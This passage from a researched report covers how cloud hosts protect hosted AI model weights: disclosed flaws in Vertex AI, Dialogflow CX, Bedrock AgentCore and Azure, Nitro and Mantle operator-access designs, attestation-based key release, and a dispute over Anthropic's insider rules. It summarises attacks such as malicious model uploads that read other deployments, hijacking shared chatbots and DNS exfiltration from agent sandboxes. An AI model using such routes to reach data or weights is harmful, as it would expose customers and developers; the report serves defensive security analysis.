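Once deployed, the harmful file ran under the same kind of account as the malicious model in ModeLeak, and like that model it could also read models from other deployments in the tenant project. Hadad read one complete model, including its trained weights. The account could also list the customer's BigQuery tables and read Google's logs for the tenant project. Hadad does not report finding language-model adapters or base weights.

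This account could still read across deployments in 2026, despite whatever Google changed after ModeLeak. Google's two fixes to the software kit, which made the bucket's name unpredictable and then added the missing ownership check, protect the upload but don't limit the account's access. Unless Google has separately narrowed that access, anyone who finds another way to run code in a deployment may reach the same models.

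Google responded quickly after Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. It gave the flaw top severity within five days and released the second repair on 15 April.

The fifth report concerns Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that all the chatbots in a project ran customer-written code in one shared environment, according to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026). Someone with basic permissions could tamper with one chatbot to control the others, read chat logs and steal credentials. The attack was nearly undetectable in Google's logs, so customers who checked them as advised could have missed it.

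### Comparable findings on Bedrock and Azure

Unit 42 found similar defaults in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, where AWS customers run AI agents. AWS's starter toolkit creates a role for each new agent, and Unit 42 found that this role covered the customer's whole AWS account instead of just that agent. An attacker who took over any agent could run other agents, read their memories and download their software. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates the report to 8 April 2026.

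AgentCore also has a sandbox for running code that agents write. AWS had described the sandbox as completely isolated, but Unit 42 found that code inside could still look up internet addresses and use those lookups to send data out. SC Media's *AWS Bedrock tool vulnerability allows data exfiltration via DNS leaks* reports that researchers at BeyondTrust, another security company, found the same gap. Unit 42 found internal AWS account details and a narrow permission to write log files, which AWS said was expected behaviour.

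AWS itself disclosed another AgentCore flaw in August 2026. *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that a logged-in user could run an agent's tools directly, bypassing the model and the controls around it. The flaw exposed only tools the customer had set up for that agent.

None of these findings involves the Model Deployment Accounts, where AWS kept Claude 3 Haiku and its tuned versions.

The closest finding on Azure is Unit 42's *Lost in Resolution*, which describes a web address that several customers could assign to their Azure OpenAI resources at the same time. The address pointed to a machine outside Azure, and whoever controlled that machine could have received customers' prompts, access keys and files, which could have included training examples. Microsoft replied that its systems consistently enforce authentication, but this doesn't fully answer the concern, because customers might have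 sent that machine the keys they use to authenticate.

*Microsoft Azure AI/ML Studio Information Disclosure*, by the security company Tenable, describes a low-severity flaw in another Azure service. As on Vertex AI, code running on the host's machines could obtain the host's credentials. Tenable had no reason to believe these credentials gave access to other customers.

Little is public about some of the flaws with the most severe ratings. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* covers a flaw that a user with few permissions could exploit to affect more than the component that contained it. Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* covers one that required no permissions. Microsoft had fixed both and recorded no exploitation of either. CVELogic's *microsoft azure_ai_foundry CVE Vulnerabilities (2)* lists another authorisation flaw in Foundry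 with a severity of 10.0, the maximum. These scores measure how badly a flaw could affect a system, not whether an attacker could have reached model weights. Microsoft says that tuned models stay in the customer's tenant, and none of the public findings shows one leaving it.

### Why the base weights stayed out of reach

The researchers gained access by running their own code in a job, a model or an agent. Supervised tuning doesn't accept customers' code, so the public research contains little information about the machines where a tuning job loads Gemini, Claude or GPT.

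Gemini's reinforcement fine-tuning does run customers' code, but none of these reports tests its sandbox.

On Vertex AI, the separation between adapters and the shared base model also helped. The researchers reached the places where Google keeps customers' files and deployed models, but Gemini's weights were apparently stored elsewhere. These reports don't prove that the base weights are safe, because the researchers tested only some of the ways in, and in 2024 Unit 42 could not tell how much of Google's restricted software it had exposed.

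### Who had to act

Some repairs left customers with more work than others. The tasks below include advice from the researchers and tasks that come from the cloud host.

| Finding | What the host changed | What remained for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Custom jobs and deployed models on Vertex AI | Undisclosed fixes, by November 2024 | Limit who can deploy models, and check each model first |
| Ray and Agent Engine identities | Nothing, as of January 2026 | Restrict the permissions that lead to these identities |
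| Agent Engine defaults | Its documentation and the way customers deploy agents | Supply a service account with fewer permissions |
| Missing ownership check in the Vertex AI kit | The kit itself, on 31 March and 15 April 2026 | Upgrade to version 1.148.0 or later |
| Shared environment in Dialogflow CX | A patch, between April and June 2026 | Look for unauthorised code |
| AgentCore toolkit roles | Its documentation | Write a narrower role for each production agent |
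| AgentCore sandbox | Its documentation, and stricter protection of new agents' credentials from 14 February 2026 | Use a private network if they need full isolation |
| Shared Azure OpenAI address | Its address records, by 30 October 2024 | Nothing |

Google could correct the software kit, but customers have to install the new version themselves, which is easy to overlook. A company that still runs an affected version may be exposed.

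Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear in this table, and Unit 42's disclosure timelines for Bedrock and Azure list only AWS and Microsoft. The two developers had nothing to repair, because the flaws were in the hosts' systems and did not reach the developers' weights. They may have been told privately, but nothing public shows that a host was required to tell them. Google, as both host and developer, heard about every Vertex AI flaw directly.

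### The dispute over default permissions

Google and AWS both treated some of these findings as configuration issues. AWS told Unit 42 that users need to understand that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system". Google said its service agents were behaving as intended, improved its documentation and recommended that customers use their own service accounts.

There is a reasonable case for broad default permissions. A service that can't reach a customer's files will fail on the first job, and Google doesn't know in advance which buckets the customer wants to use. The customer knows this and can narrow the permissions. Under the shared responsibility model, managing access is largely the customer's task. Several of the attacks also start with someone the customer has already let into its project.

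The researchers answer that default settings matter more than the settings a customer could choose. Shparaga and Hasson call service agents "invisible" because Google creates them and often gives them broad permissions automatically. Unit 42 considers broad default permissions a design flaw, and points out that documenting a behaviour does not make its security consequences obvious. If most customers keep the defaults, the host has in effect decided what an attacker can reach. The reports include no count of customers who do, so this part of the argument depends on a plausible guess about how busy teams set up software.

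The researchers are more persuasive about Ray. A manager who gives someone a role called "Viewer" has chosen carefully, and would not expect the role to include full control of a machine and write access to the company's data.

The configuration argument doesn't hold for the account that serves deployed models. That account belongs to Google's tenant project, so customers can't narrow its permissions. Only Google can stop it from reading one deployment's models on behalf of another.

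Hosts can also tighten a default without breaking what customers already run. When AWS strengthened protection of agents' credentials in February 2026, it applied the stricter setting to newly deployed agents and let customers turn off the weaker one on older agents. Google could similarly give its service agents narrow permissions in new projects and leave existing projects unchanged until their owners choose to switch.

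Customers can limit the damage by using separate projects. Unit 42 advises keeping test environments apart from production. Each customer project has its own tenant projects, so a bank that kept its tuned Gemini in one project and tried out downloaded models in another would have protected its adapter from the malicious model in ModeLeak.

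## Keeping the cloud host's own staff away from the weights

The flaws in Vertex AI gave outsiders and junior users access they should not have had, whereas some of a cloud host's own engineers need access to the machines to do their jobs. Hosts usually manage this access with rules and records. AWS gives its staff access only to the systems a task requires, and only while the task lasts. It also requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations and traces every action to a named individual. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a record of some access by Google staff.

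These measures work only as well as the host enforces them, and neither Anthropic nor a bank that tunes a model can see whether AWS has made an exception. Hosts and developers have therefore tried to remove operator access, the ability of the host's staff to read what is on its machines, so that the host can't make exceptions. Most of this work protects inference, the use of a finished model. How far it protects training jobs is much less clear.

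### Amazon's servers without a login

AWS rents out virtual machines under the name EC2. In 2017 it launched the Nitro System, its own hardware and software for dividing a physical server among customers. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or open its encrypted disks. Engineers who maintain a server can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. Even the most senior engineer can't bypass this restriction, because AWS built no way to do so.

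This makes some faults harder to fix. When engineers can't diagnose a subtle problem on the live server, AWS has to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

In late 2022, AWS commissioned NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review of specific claims. NCC Group examined the administrative commands and how AWS develops, deploys and manages them. It noted that AWS had chosen a design in which a compromise by a malicious user would do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. AWS quotes NCC Group's statement that, "as a matter of design", it found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims.

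The review is good evidence that the design makes sense. It is weaker evidence about the servers AWS runs today, because it is more than three years old and concerns the architecture. AWS says it has also written Nitro's restrictions on operator access into its service terms, which would give customers a contractual claim if AWS broke them.

Nitro covers training at least when a company rents an EC2 machine to train its own model. AWS applies Nitro to EC2 machines with graphics chips and with Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, and mentions training among the uses it wants to secure. A company that trains on one of these machines gets the same protection as one that only runs a model.

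But Nitro protects whoever rents the virtual machine from the people who run the server underneath. On Bedrock, the renter is AWS's own Bedrock team, which operates the Model Deployment Accounts. Nitro doesn't keep a renter's own staff out, so by itself it would not stop a Bedrock engineer from logging in to a Bedrock machine. Amazon treats letting customers isolate AI data from their own users and software as a separate goal. To shut out the Bedrock team, AWS had to change what runs inside the virtual machine.

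### Mantle and "zero operator access"

AWS says it has done this with Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine (the software that loads models and answers requests). *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which AWS published in December 2025, claims that AWS's operators have no technical means of reading customers' data. AWS left out the usual tools for logging in to a machine remotely. Mantle accepts a software update only after verifying its signature, so an engineer can't simply install a program that copies data.

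The parts of Mantle that handle model weights also use attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what software a machine is running. On Mantle, a security component called NitroTPM produces this report. AWS does not say who checks the reports. If only AWS does, they help it catch unapproved software on its own machines but give Anthropic no proof of what those machines are running. NCC Group's review can't resolve this, because it came more than two years before AWS described Mantle.

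AWS later extended the claim to every model on Bedrock. As of August 2026, AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* said that both of the service's inference endpoints run on Mantle, so all models benefit from zero operator access. By late November, AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* still described both endpoints as using Mantle but had dropped the sentence about operator access. AWS may only have been shortening the text. Still, "zero" was always a strong word for a service where AWS staff review some customers' prompts to Anthropic's Fable models. The claim makes more sense applied to the engineers who run the machines than to everyone who works for AWS.

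### Do Bedrock's training jobs run under the same design?

AWS has not publicly claimed that Mantle's protections against operator access cover fine-tuning. Its post on Mantle mentions fine-tuning once, as one of the changing workloads that led to the new engine. The rest of the post is about inference, and the customer data AWS promises to protect consists of prompts and answers. AWS (2026) also describes Mantle as an engine for "model serving". AWS's detailed security instructions to customers for customisation jobs cover roles, private networks and encryption keys, but do not mention operator access or attestation.

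The one piece of evidence that training does run on Mantle is the name of an address. In February 2026, AWS extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Customers submit these jobs through an address called bedrock-mantle, according to AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs*, which lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. But AWS has explained that the name refers to the address and not the engine behind it, so the jobs could run on entirely different machines.

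The code that scores the model's answers in these jobs runs on Lambda, an AWS service for running short programs. AWS lists Lambda as having zero operator access, but this covers only the scoring, not the training. The list, which AWS presents as a set of examples, does not include Bedrock.

Even if Mantle handled training, most Claude 3 Haiku fine-tuning jobs would probably have run before it did. AWS described Mantle 13 months after it made Haiku's fine-tuning generally available, and less than three months before it stopped accepting new Haiku fine-tuning jobs.

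Training jobs most likely ran on Nitro machines, which kept out the people who maintain the servers. What kept out the Bedrock team is unknown. AWS told customers in January 2025 that this team had no access to their data, but it may have relied on permissions and monitoring to ensure this. AWS made no equivalent public promise about Anthropic's weights during training.

### How attestation releases a key

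With Nitro, the developer must trust the host's account of how its machines work. Confidential computing is meant to replace some of that trust with evidence. The developer keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key to a machine only after receiving proof of what software that machine is running.

The most detailed public design from any of the three developers is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Pattern Labs is a security company that has since changed its name to Irregular. Their design centres on an enclave, a part of a machine whose memory the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. Loading a model works like this:

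1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted files with the host. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The host starts a small program, the loader, inside an enclave. The hardware turns off debugging tools that could expose what the loader is doing.
3. The hardware measures the software by computing hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the program.
4. The loader creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the hashes into an attestation document and signs it.
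5. The loader sends the document to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back.
6. The loader uses its private key to recover the weights' key, and decrypts the weights inside the enclave.

The host's own programs carry all these messages but can't read the weights or their key. If an engineer at the host changed the loader to save the decrypted weights to a disk, the hashes would no longer match, and the key service would withhold the key.

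A large model runs mainly on accelerators (graphics chips or other AI chips), so the protected area has to include them. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are built to receive encrypted data and decrypt it in their own protected memory. Nvidia runs a service that checks a combined attestation from the processor and the graphics chip before the machine gets any keys.

Without such support, the host can attach an ordinary accelerator to the enclave and block all other software from using the accelerator. Data then travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

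### Who controls the key

Attestation protects the weights from the host only if the host can't get the key some other way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Where the key service runs | Who controls the key | Who might still get it |
|---|---|---|
| In the host's own key service, under the developer's account | The developer sets the rules, and the host runs the service | The host, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account |
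| On a machine that belongs to the developer | The developer | Anyone who breaks into that machine or finds a mistake in the developer's key service |
| Inside the enclave | No person, because the key never leaves the enclave | Anyone who finds a serious flaw in the enclave |

The host's key service is the easiest to use, since it may already be able to check an enclave's attestation. It also offers the least protection against the host, which could bypass the rules on a service it operates. An attacker with the developer's administrator password could decrypt the weights with one change to the rules.

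The developer can solve this by running the service on its own machine, but the engineering is difficult. The developer has to guard the keys, check attestations correctly and secure a connection that may cross the internet. Keeping the key inside the enclave avoids that connection, but many enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key could be lost if the enclave shut down.

RAND's 2024 work on securing weights defines five levels of protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the top two, which are meant to defend against states and other highly capable attackers, effectively require the key to stay inside the enclave.

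In its description of Mantle, AWS does not say who holds the key that decrypts Claude's weights. If AWS runs the key service and sets its rules, encryption protects the weights from someone who steals the stored files but not from AWS as a company.

### What Anthropic was building

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the company's own version. Most of the inference server would run outside the protected area, where engineers could change it often without putting the weights at risk. A small loader on a separate virtual machine would decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerator. The loader would accept only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code.

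Under the plan, Anthropic still had to trust its compute providers. It found that the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established, so in the meantime it would rely on the providers to secure their buildings and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines on one server. A dishonest employee of the cloud host might work on either of these. In this form, the design did more to limit which of Anthropic's own programs could reach the weights than to keep out the host.

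Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and did not commit to any particular product. It also did not say whether it would use the design on Bedrock, where AWS operates the inference engine. But it was exploring a way for other parties to check the trusted code themselves and run their own key services, which would suit a cloud partnership.

### What Microsoft and Google offer

Microsoft and Google both sell confidential virtual machines, which encrypt all of their memory and are isolated from the host. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from AI, explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that these machines are meant to work much like ordinary virtual machines, so developers no longer have to rewrite their programs. Google also offers Confidential Space, where a customer packages a program and signs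 its measurements so that others can verify what is running.

Cohere uses this kind of technology to run its own language models in Model Vault Encrypted, a product designed for inference. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the model runs in a confidential virtual machine and that a service run by Intel checks the attestation, so the cloud operator does not check its own machine.

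Microsoft and Google sell these machines, but that doesn't show they use them to tune GPT or Gemini. Google's 2023 design suggests it did not, because Google staff with a valid business reason could enter the tenant project where the tuning job runs.

Confidential computing would also serve a different purpose at each company. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's weights, so hiding them from Microsoft as a company would make little sense, but confidential computing could still stop individual employees from copying them. Google, too, would be protecting Gemini's weights from its own staff.

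Google also offers Gemini on a customer's own premises, through Google Distributed Cloud. There, the customer controls the building and the servers, and Google is the outside developer that wants its weights kept secret. In a general design NVIDIA has published for closed models in this situation, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code, while the customer controls what data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log. If Google follows a similar design, a bank could own the server that runs Gemini without being able to read the model.

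Nvidia presents its design as a way to run inference. To tune the model on its own premises, a bank would need more, because the protected area would have to hold both the bank's training examples and Google's weights, and the tuned model would have to be stored somewhere.

### Why training is harder to protect

Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training and fine-tuning out of their design, as well as the links between accelerators, and both omissions matter for a fine-tuning job.

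The most basic difference between training and inference is what has to leave the enclave. Inference only needs to send out text, so the loader can keep the weights inside at all times. Training produces new weights, and the program has to save an adapter or a full tuned model at the end, usually with checkpoints along the way in case the job fails. The loader therefore has to let weights out, but only in encrypted form, and someone has to decide who holds the key.

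The customer's key alone would be the wrong choice for some of these files. If a bank's job produced a full tuned copy of Claude that the bank's key alone could open, anyone who obtained both the file and the key would have Claude, so the developer would want its own key to protect the file as well. The bank's key alone could protect an adapter without exposing the developer's model.

Large outputs also interfere with a safeguard Anthropic uses for its weights, a limit on how much data can leave a server. Answers to prompts are small, so the limit can be tight. But a server allowed to send out full-size checkpoints could also send out stolen weights.

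When several groups of accelerators train one model on different examples, they have to combine their gradients at every step, which creates traffic between machines. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 needs one gradient value per weight, or about 350 gigabytes per step if each value takes as much space as a weight. Over 1,000 steps, one set of gradients would total 350 terabytes, compared with about 35 gigabytes for Hu and colleagues' 35-megabyte adapter. Actual traffic depends on the number of machines and how they divide the model.

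Gradients are sensitive too, so all of this has to stay encrypted or inside the protected area. In simple training, the total change to the weights is the sum of the gradients multiplied by the learning rate. Someone who recorded every gradient could therefore work out what the tuning had done without opening the finished model.

In April 2024, AWS announced plans to protect these links with end-to-end encryption on machines with its Trainium2 chips and Nvidia's Blackwell chips (AWSInsider, 2024). Both chips support secure communication between devices. The plan was for machines that customers run on EC2, so it doesn't show how Bedrock runs a tuning job.

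These protections should also slow training more than inference. Attestation adds little delay because it normally happens once, when the machine starts, and NVIDIA points out that it does not slow individual requests. The continuing slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips. In inference, the weights can move to the accelerator once and stay there, so the data still to be encrypted is mainly prompts, answers and any traffic between linked accelerators. Training adds gradients and checkpoints. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give no measurements of the slowdown for either.

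Purely mathematical methods need no special hardware but require far more computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an answer came from a particular model, but according to MIRI they make inference several orders of magnitude slower.

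Finally, engineers may need to investigate failed training jobs, but an enclave turns off the tools they would normally use. If a bank's fully sealed training job crashed, the bank might have to reproduce the problem with harmless data, much as AWS does with faults on Nitro servers.

Despite these difficulties, Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly describe a version of confidential training in which a developer would do all its training and fine-tuning inside an enclave and encrypt the finished model before it left the enclave. They suggest this for the most dangerous models, whose weights even the developer's own staff should never have in readable form. They leave the design of such a system to others.

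### What the developer still has to trust

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it, because anyone who stole the signing key could forge a report for a machine running malicious software. With chips from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, the signature comes from a company other than the cloud host. But AWS designs the Nitro system that signs its reports, so a developer that wants protection from AWS still has to trust AWS's hardware and its handling of the signing key. NCC Group's review offers some reassurance, but it doesn't replace an independent signature.

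The hardware may also have flaws. A mistake in an accelerator's firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, might let someone read protected memory or turn debugging back on. Someone could also plant such a flaw in a supply-chain attack, before the machine reaches the data centre. Cohere's *Security Model* also lists side channels among the risks it can't fully eliminate. These are indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes, that can reveal what a chip is processing.

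Physical attacks are especially hard to guard against when the host is the suspected attacker, because the host controls the building. Cohere lists measuring a chip's power use and probing its circuits among the remaining risks. Memory encryption makes it harder to read data from a machine someone has opened, but Anthropic's 2025 plan still depended on the provider's physical security.

Confidential computing may stop the host from reading Claude's weights, but the host can still turn the machine off. Cohere acknowledges the same limit for its own product.

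The loader runs inside the enclave and has to handle readable weights, so a bug in it could expose them even if the hardware works perfectly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the loader small and letting both the developer and the host inspect its source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which the developer and the host each compile the same code separately and check that the results are identical. Otherwise, a party that built the program alone could add something that is not in the source.

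If someone finds a flaw in an approved loader, the developer has to release a fixed version and remove the old one from the key service's list. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to get the weights.

A thief could also copy the encrypted weights and wait for someone to steal the key or break the encryption. This is less of a worry for a closed model than for medical records, because the model loses value as it ages.

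Even if all of this works, the developer still has to guard against its own staff, some of whom can change the rules of its key service. If one of them approves a malicious loader, every check will pass and the key service will release the key.

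## Who answers for weights held by a cloud partner

If Claude's weights leaked from an Amazon data centre, most of the broken public promises would be Anthropic's. Amazon might owe Anthropic compensation under their contract, which is private. The public rules come from developers' published security policies and from laws in the European Union and California, and nearly all of them bind the developer rather than the host.

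### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since September 2023, is a voluntary commitment to strengthen the company's safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Until 2026, Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the weights. ASL-2 was the baseline, aimed at opportunistic attackers. A model needed ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

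Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May and reports that Anthropic also restricted outbound network traffic to help detect and prevent theft of the weights.

The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version then in force, required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal weights. It covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's "internal employees", and state programmes that attack widely with known methods. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with the resources of a state and the skill to develop new kinds of attack.

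In a footnote, Anthropic limited its promise about employees to guarding against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders working for a state. Until 14 May 2025, eight days before the ASL-3 announcement, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

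Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It was concerned about the weapons risk from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause that than a theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the model would not change the risk much.

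To meet the standard, Anthropic had to model the threats, align its controls with established security frameworks, and plan audits that included testing by outside experts. It also had to document how its models would meet these criteria in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ. The ASL-3 standard on misuse had the same requirement for partner environments.

Under the partner criterion, Anthropic could not claim that the standard applied only to its own systems. But the criterion required only documentation, and did not set minimum controls for the host or require a right of inspection. A senior Anthropic official also had to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The result of any such review of the Amazon partnership is not public.

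Anthropic would find it hard to apply many of its planned ASL-3 controls on a cloud partner's systems. Under the plan it drew up in October 2024 and still publishes (Anthropic, 2026), staff would get temporary access to weights only with a hardware security key, a justification and a colleague's approval. Anthropic would also plant fake weights as traps for intruders and regularly audit its cloud environments. Anthropic can't enter the Bedrock accounts that hold Claude, so AWS would have to apply equivalent controls there.

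### The argument that Anthropic was not meeting its standard

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, had already shared roughly the same argument with the company a month or two earlier. He published it on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer Claude too. His argument has four premises:

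1. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams. Nothing in the policy exempts teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Their staff are not Anthropic's "insiders", and they don't belong among the ten or so groups with state-level resources.
2. Weights covered by ASL-3 are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres. Habryka inferred this from the number of cloud regions that offer Claude.
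3. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter access logs, or arrange for a new copy of Claude to start on a machine of its choosing. Anthropic probably has no cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own that would reveal this.
4. A competent team with that much physical access could extract the weights, for instance by copying the machine's memory.

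Weights are therefore at most as secure as the companies that host them. Habryka added, with little confidence, that the Microsoft deal might make security worse, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's.

He thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would attempt a theft within a year at about 6%. He compared the scandal that would likely follow a theft to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he complained that the policy did not mean what it appeared to mean.

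The second premise is broadly right, since hosts need Claude's weights to serve it, but counting regions may overstate the number of sites that hold them. The third is an informed guess about arrangements that Anthropic keeps confidential. The fourth is better supported, since Anthropic's 2025 plan still relied on its compute providers for physical security. Amazon's Nitro restrictions on maintenance staff leave open what a team could do with physical control of the hardware and an executive's backing.

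### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked him to confirm that even a host's executives could not extract the weights. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

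These two answers are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic counts some people at its hosts as insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, defended that view in the comments. He said the threat Habryka described was out of scope and cited a definition of insider threats from the US government's cybersecurity agency that he thought supported his reading. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

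When questioned, Karnofsky narrowed his definition to people authorised to access the weights, and said he did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had that authority. He later said that partner employees who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights were in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details.

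The dispute therefore turns on how to read the footnote:

| Who is a sophisticated insider? | Which of the host's staff does the standard leave out? | What would Anthropic have to show? |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who work for Anthropic | None | That a host's espionage team could not get the weights, even with an executive's help |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | Everyone who can reach the machines | Protection only from staff without such access |
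| Anyone authorised to access the weights | Only those with that authority | That everyone else at the host can't get the weights |

Habryka estimated that the broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he and others had assumed. He also pointed out that if a rival's chief executive counted as an insider, Anthropic could send that person unencrypted weights without breaching its policy.

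The wording supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and justified the exclusion in the changelog by the small number of employees involved. Someone reading both would not expect the exclusion to cover an Amazon executive. The best argument for Anthropic is that the footnote defines insiders by their access, without specifying who must employ them.

Karnofsky's narrower definition doesn't fully support Anthropic's position either. If staff without authority over the weights are in scope, Anthropic must be able to keep them out even when an executive helps them. Neither side has published evidence that would settle whether Anthropic can do this, so Habryka's conclusion remains plausible but unproven.

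The answer mattered because, under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not meet the standard for a model that needed it, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not find any, Anthropic had committed to delete the weights.

### What happened to the partner criterion

Karnofsky promised to argue for a clearer or revised rule in the next version of the policy. That version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and omitted the rule, including the partner criterion, the list of attackers and the footnote on insiders. The changelog of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, does not show the criterion being restored in any of the four updates after version 3.0.

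Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. If Clinton was right that these already extended to cloud partners, they should still do so. But the policy no longer requires Anthropic to document how a partner's environment meets the standard, so a critic would find it harder to identify a breach.

The aim is also more modest. For models at the first weapons threshold, Anthropic expects to be able to argue that theft won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument might still hold if an Amazon espionage team copied Claude for commercial advantage.

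For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security, including protection from malicious insiders up to a company's chief executive. It says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. The blogger thezvi therefore overstates the policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by welcoming this protection as something security must now do. Anthropic's passage on insiders mentions employees and contractors but not a cloud host's staff.

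According to the same recommendations, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". In Habryka's scenario, a developer could therefore follow Anthropic's most ambitious advice without defending its weights from Amazon, Google and Microsoft if those companies joined such a regime.

Anthropic now gives much of the detail in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes an appendix on weight security. In a later report, Anthropic admitted that some monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside blogger's commentary.

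Arrangements with hosts may be harder for the public to see, because Anthropic's policy lets it redact details that contracts with third parties, which could include Amazon and Google, require it to keep confidential. An outside reviewer would see more, but the policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers models able to speed up research dramatically and has significant redactions.

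### What a fine-tuning job adds

The LessWrong dispute is about hosting in general. If a host's employee could copy Claude from a server that answers prompts, they would not need a fine-tuning job to do it.

The dispute also didn't cover Claude 3 Haiku, the one Claude model that Bedrock customers could fine-tune. Haiku was almost certainly never subject to the ASL-3 criterion on partners. All of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2 when it published version 2.2, and in February 2026 it still kept Claude Sonnet 4, a newer and more capable model, under ASL-2. The ASL-2 security standard required physical security and reviews of vendors and suppliers, but aimed only to stop most opportunistic attackers.

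ASL-3 might help explain why AWS never offered fine-tuning for a later Claude, but it can't be the whole reason. Sonnet 4 was under ASL-2 as well, and AWS's public documentation lists no fine-tuning for it.

If a host fine-tuned an ASL-3 model, the weights would be harder to protect. The training software would be another system that processes the weights, with its own engineers, and its large outputs would make it harder to maintain limits on outbound traffic.

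Fine-tuning also makes it harder to meet the standard on misuse. Anthropic has warned about unmoderated fine-tuning, so someone would have to screen customers' examples. AWS promises that model developers never receive those examples, so either AWS would have to screen them for Anthropic or the two companies would have to weaken that promise. Anthropic would still be answerable under its own policy for how well the screening worked.

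When Anthropic tested how dangerous a model could become under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it left a margin in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or stole it and trained it further.

### RAND's five levels

Anthropic's ASL numbers are easy to confuse with the security levels in RAND's 2024 study of weight security, which many developers use as a common scale. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker that the defences should stop:

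| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations in their normal operations |
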